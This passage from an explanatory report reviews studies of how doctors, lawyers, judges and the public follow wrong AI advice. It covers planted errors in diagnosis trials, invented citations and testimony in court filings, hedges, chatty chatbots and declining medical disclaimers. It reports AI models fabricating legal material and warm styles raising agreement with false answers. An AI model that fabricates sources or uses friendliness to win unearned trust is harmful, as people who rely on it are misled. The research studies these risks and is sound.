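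The physicians may have trusted the labels because they were labels, not because an AI had assigned them. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task that did not attribute the labels to an AI, and neither version had a group without labels. The physicians also had no additional information, such as a medical history, and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the findings to real decisions.

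### Mammography in the laboratory and in practice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a laboratory experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. This kind of AI reads images and is not an LLM. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. Very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% correctly when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct.

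These are some of the largest effects of wrong advice on doctors. Yet AI improved screening in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

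The two results are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues chose how often the suggestions were wrong to study the response, whereas the Swedish radiologists saw errors at the rate a working system made them. Some of those radiologists may well have missed a cancer because the AI did, but the extra cancers found outnumbered any missed this way. This is weak evidence about chatbots, which answer a much wider range of questions and may be wrong more often.

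### Invented citations in court

The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Similar filings have continued. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about material invented by AI held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most of them involve people representing themselves, not lawyers.

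In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief appealing a client's murder conviction. The brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons told the court that he had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary", The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. He could have checked the summary against the transcript.

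Judges have made such mistakes too. Two US federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors that included made-up quotations, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*.

In each of these cases someone failed to check the AI's output, but the cases don't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented citations they remove before filing. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so its count omits fabrications that no one noticed. Charlotin notes that the total number of fake citations must be larger.

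The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". If he is right about the cause, lawyers may be receiving fewer fake citations but checking no more carefully than before.

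Answers from specialised tools still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that search for sources before answering.

### Experiments with lawyers, judges and law students

Few experiments have given legal professionals wrong AI advice and recorded what they did. One of the closest is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, which is common in debt collection. The paper studies an AI tool that checks whether a case meets each legal requirement and makes recommendations to court staff. Reviewers caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations but followed some, and the gains from its correct recommendations outweighed the losses from its wrong ones.

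That comparison used different people with and without the tool, so it cannot show which reviewers changed their minds. Its results still broadly match the medical findings.

Research on judges mostly concerns older software, such as tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds that such tools have had a very modest effect at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It also calls the research "still in its infancy". A judge who discounts a risk score might respond differently to an LLM's well-written draft of a ruling.

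Randomised trials with law students have measured the quality of their work but have not included deliberately planted errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students completed six legal tasks with a research tool that searches legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both kinds of AI improved their work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the search tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while the reasoning model introduced new ones. The students evidently left some of those in their finished work, but the totals don't show how many others they caught.

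### Training as a remedy

Teaching professionals about AI's limits is not enough to prevent these failures. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of such teaching and still followed wrong advice. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial included none, so we cannot tell from it how much the training helped.

Some evidence suggests that AI training helps physicians use LLMs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that physicians given GPT-4 in one early trial did not improve significantly, while later work suggests larger benefits when physicians get AI training along with LLM support. The trials also differed in other ways, including the cases and the physicians.

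In a field experiment reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in Pakistan to three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT with general training on technology and law, and the third received the general training alone. Only about a quarter of the judges had ever used an LLM, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Judges who received the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training also lowered the share of inappropriate delegation to the AI. Training that only made judges suspicious would probably have reduced their use of the tool. However, the delegation measure covers what judges asked the AI to do, not whether they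 noticed its mistakes.

Knowing the risks does not guarantee that a person will check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware ruling from November 2026. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. The cases he cited were real, so someone had to read them, not just search for their names, to find the problem.

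*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Qazi trial, tested a way to help physicians at the moment of decision. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They may have done better by relying on the traffic light as a second opinion, rather than by checking the advice more carefully.

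## How tone, stated uncertainty and disclaimers affect reliance

A simpler alternative to those traffic lights is to have the model include an estimate of its uncertainty with its advice. Designers can also change how friendly its tone is, or add a warning that it makes mistakes. Any of these might make people rely on AI more or less. To improve decisions, though, they have to make people more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones.

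### Hedges and confidence scores

In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues tested hedges in an LLM's answers to medical questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that in this experiment the first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but..." made participants rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal hedge ("there is an uncertainty, but...") worked less well. Participants could also consult other sources, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that web searches reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but that participants with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

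A hedge at the start of an answer covers all of it, even if only one claim is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more specific ways to mark uncertainty with 192 people, all with a degree and none in a medical job. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions, choosing between two options after reading an answer from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. All four groups read the same answers. The first saw no markings, and the second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded a darker red where the model's uncertainty was higher.

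The table gives the researchers' model estimates.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the markings significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

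The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no markings, and clicked fewer of the links in the answers. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. The diagram may have reassured people, as the citations may have reassured Chanda's physicians. But the web searches people skipped were mostly ones they did not need. With the diagram, they searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right.

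The quality of the scores may explain why accuracy did not improve. The model itself produced them, and Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted the study to reflect how current methods behave. They note that LLMs often remain overconfident when wrong.

A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reader follows every unhedged answer but rejects one hedged answer in four. If the AI hedges 20 answers at random, about 16 of them are right and 4 wrong, so the reader rejects 4 right answers and 1 wrong one. If the AI instead hedges 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, the reader rejects 4 wrong answers and 1 right one. The wording of the hedge and the reader's response to it are the same in both cases.

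Even accurate scores can mark only what an answer contains, so they give no warning of an error of omission.

### Friendly chatbots

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* (2026), an experiment published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested whether a chatty manner leads people to trust false health information. Liao and Sundar told 477 US adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them scripted falsehoods. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). According to a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the assistant had a chatty version and a plain one, and only the chatty one greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier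 in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter.

People trusted the chatty version of the assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Век reports that the chatty manner did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective, but McVerry writes that people found the chattier assistant's information more credible. The two accounts are consistent only if people's credibility ratings partly reflected how they felt about the assistant, not just whether they thought its claims were correct.

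These participants knew they were talking to an AI, so if Liao and Sundar are right about the cause, a chatty manner could offset some of the wariness that an AI label produces. If someone trusts an assistant because it seems less like a machine, a warning about accuracy might not address the reason for that trust.

The assistant stated falsehoods in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatty manner would have raised trust in correct information just as much. Yazan and colleagues tested both right and wrong answers, but on general knowledge rather than health. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per capita, along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, emotional language, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue.

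Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (logistic regression coefficient 0.72, p = .030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that it increases over-reliance. However, the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66) and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, and there is little sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had no significant effect on overall accuracy. The result might differ if the chatbot were wrong more or less than half the time.

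The difference in style was also fairly small. On a seven-point scale, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed quite warm.

Similarly, people with more general trust in chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People who rated their familiarity with AI and chatbot concepts higher were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. This is only a correlation, so teaching people those concepts might not have the same effect.

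Yazan and colleagues also describe a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse.

### Getting people to check

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to verify the assistant's answers. Some participants had no way to check. Others saw only a cue, which McVerry describes as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect and Век describes as a "check this information" button that did not work. A third group had to click a button to check before continuing, and a fourth could click it if they wished.

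The cue alone made almost no difference to trust. Of the 122 people who could choose, 61 clicked the button, according to Век. Those who clicked found the information less credible and trusted the assistant less than those who did not. Some of this difference may have existed beforehand, since people who choose to check may already be suspicious.

Checking is harder in ordinary use because there is rarely a button that gives the answer. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online crowd workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice. People both checked and followed information from chatbots less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Some of those who didn't check may therefore have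 read the answer and ignored it.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer also seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages their 199 participants opened. For every question, 82 consulted a non-AI web page, while 63 never consulted one. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether participants checked.

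Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy either, but consulting another AI did. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results often mislead, so web searches may be more useful for ordinary health questions, though people who check an answer can still end up with the wrong one.

### How often models give disclaimers

AI models now seldom include disclaimers in answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

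The years are the models' release years. Sharma and colleagues queried all the models in early 2025, so the figures compare older models with newer ones and do not show what users saw in each year. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline from 2023 to 2025 is better supported because the 2023 average covers three models and the 2025 average covers four.

Disclaimers were less common where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all the models, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety, compared with 12.6% of answers about mental health.

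Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimer rates for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results do not support the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average across the four models is about 10%.

The reason for the decline in disclaimers is unknown. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* (O'Donnell), Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher on the HealthTap experiments, suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. Another possibility is that developers see less need for them as models improve. On medical images, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64).

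A newer audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), produced a higher figure. It collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. An LLM classified the answers and found a disclaimer in 11% of them and advice to consult a professional in 85%. The second figure may be too high, because in a sample of 200 answers, the LLM found such advice in 85% and human coders found it in 74%.

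The models' answers varied with who was asking. When a patient or caregiver described the case, 95% of answers recommended consulting a professional and 14% included a disclaimer. When a clinician described the same case, the figures were 66% and 6%. Disclaimer rates also varied widely between models. Of the 41 models, 21 included disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included them in 91%.

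The rise from 0.97% to 11% does not mean that disclaimers are coming back, because the two audits are not directly comparable. Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, a subject on which the models in the earlier audit gave more disclaimers than average. They also described whole cases instead of using short search queries, tested a different set of models and counted disclaimers differently. Even the same model had very different rates in the two audits. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers in the earlier audit, but in no more than 24% of its answers to any type of asker in the later one.

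Both audits also sent questions directly to the models rather than through the apps that most people use, so they missed the notices those apps always display, such as the "AI can make mistakes" line in ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Whether disclaimers help

Evidence on short warnings is mixed. The cue in Liao and Sundar's experiment barely affected trust, but according to Villavicencio and colleagues, Metzger and colleagues reduced over-trust by adding disclaimers about the limitations of LLMs.

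Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation works better than a short notice. In their preregistered experiment, 500 US adults read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. The 116 people in the baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. The cards came in four versions, which covered either risks of LLMs in general or risks specific to health. Two of the versions also explained features of LLMs that lead to these risks, such as generating text from probabilities.

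People who read the cards trusted LLMs less for health information than the baseline group did (2.73 versus 3.13 out of 5; d = −0.45, a small to medium effect). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how LLMs work made no significant difference. The cards also reduced people's preference for LLMs over search engines for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

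The researchers had hoped the cards would also make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM, but average confidence did not differ significantly between people with the cards (3.85) and those without (3.97). In written comments, many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

The cards' effect on confidence depended on what people already knew about LLMs. In the baseline group, those who understood LLMs least trusted them most and felt most certain about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, but made only the better-informed more confident. A loss of confidence might have been an improvement for the others, since they may have been too sure of themselves. The experiment did not measure whether people made good decisions about when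 to use an LLM.

The experiment also did not compare correct advice with incorrect advice. All participants saw the same unedited answers from GPT-5.2, and the researchers did not have professionals check them. The lower trust might therefore have matched the quality of the answers either better or worse. Because every group saw some kind of warning, the experiment also cannot show the effect of the short notice alone.

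A general loss of trust can make decisions worse. A warning that affects all advice equally helps only when the AI does more harm than good. The invented person from the first section improved from 70 to 78 with the better of the two AIs, correcting 12 errors and losing 4 right answers. If a warning makes them half as likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, they correct 6 errors, lose 2 right answers and score 74 instead of 78. With the worse AI, the same warning raises their score from 61 to 65.5.

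If 95% of answers to patients and caregivers include advice to see a professional, that advice, like the general warning "AI can make mistakes", does little to help them identify the doubtful answers. Unlike the warning, it does at least give them something to do.

No participants in these experiments had to decide what to do about a legal problem, so the results may not apply to law. A notice that a chatbot is not a lawyer could have less effect on someone who cannot afford a lawyer than a similar medical notice has on a patient who can easily see a doctor.
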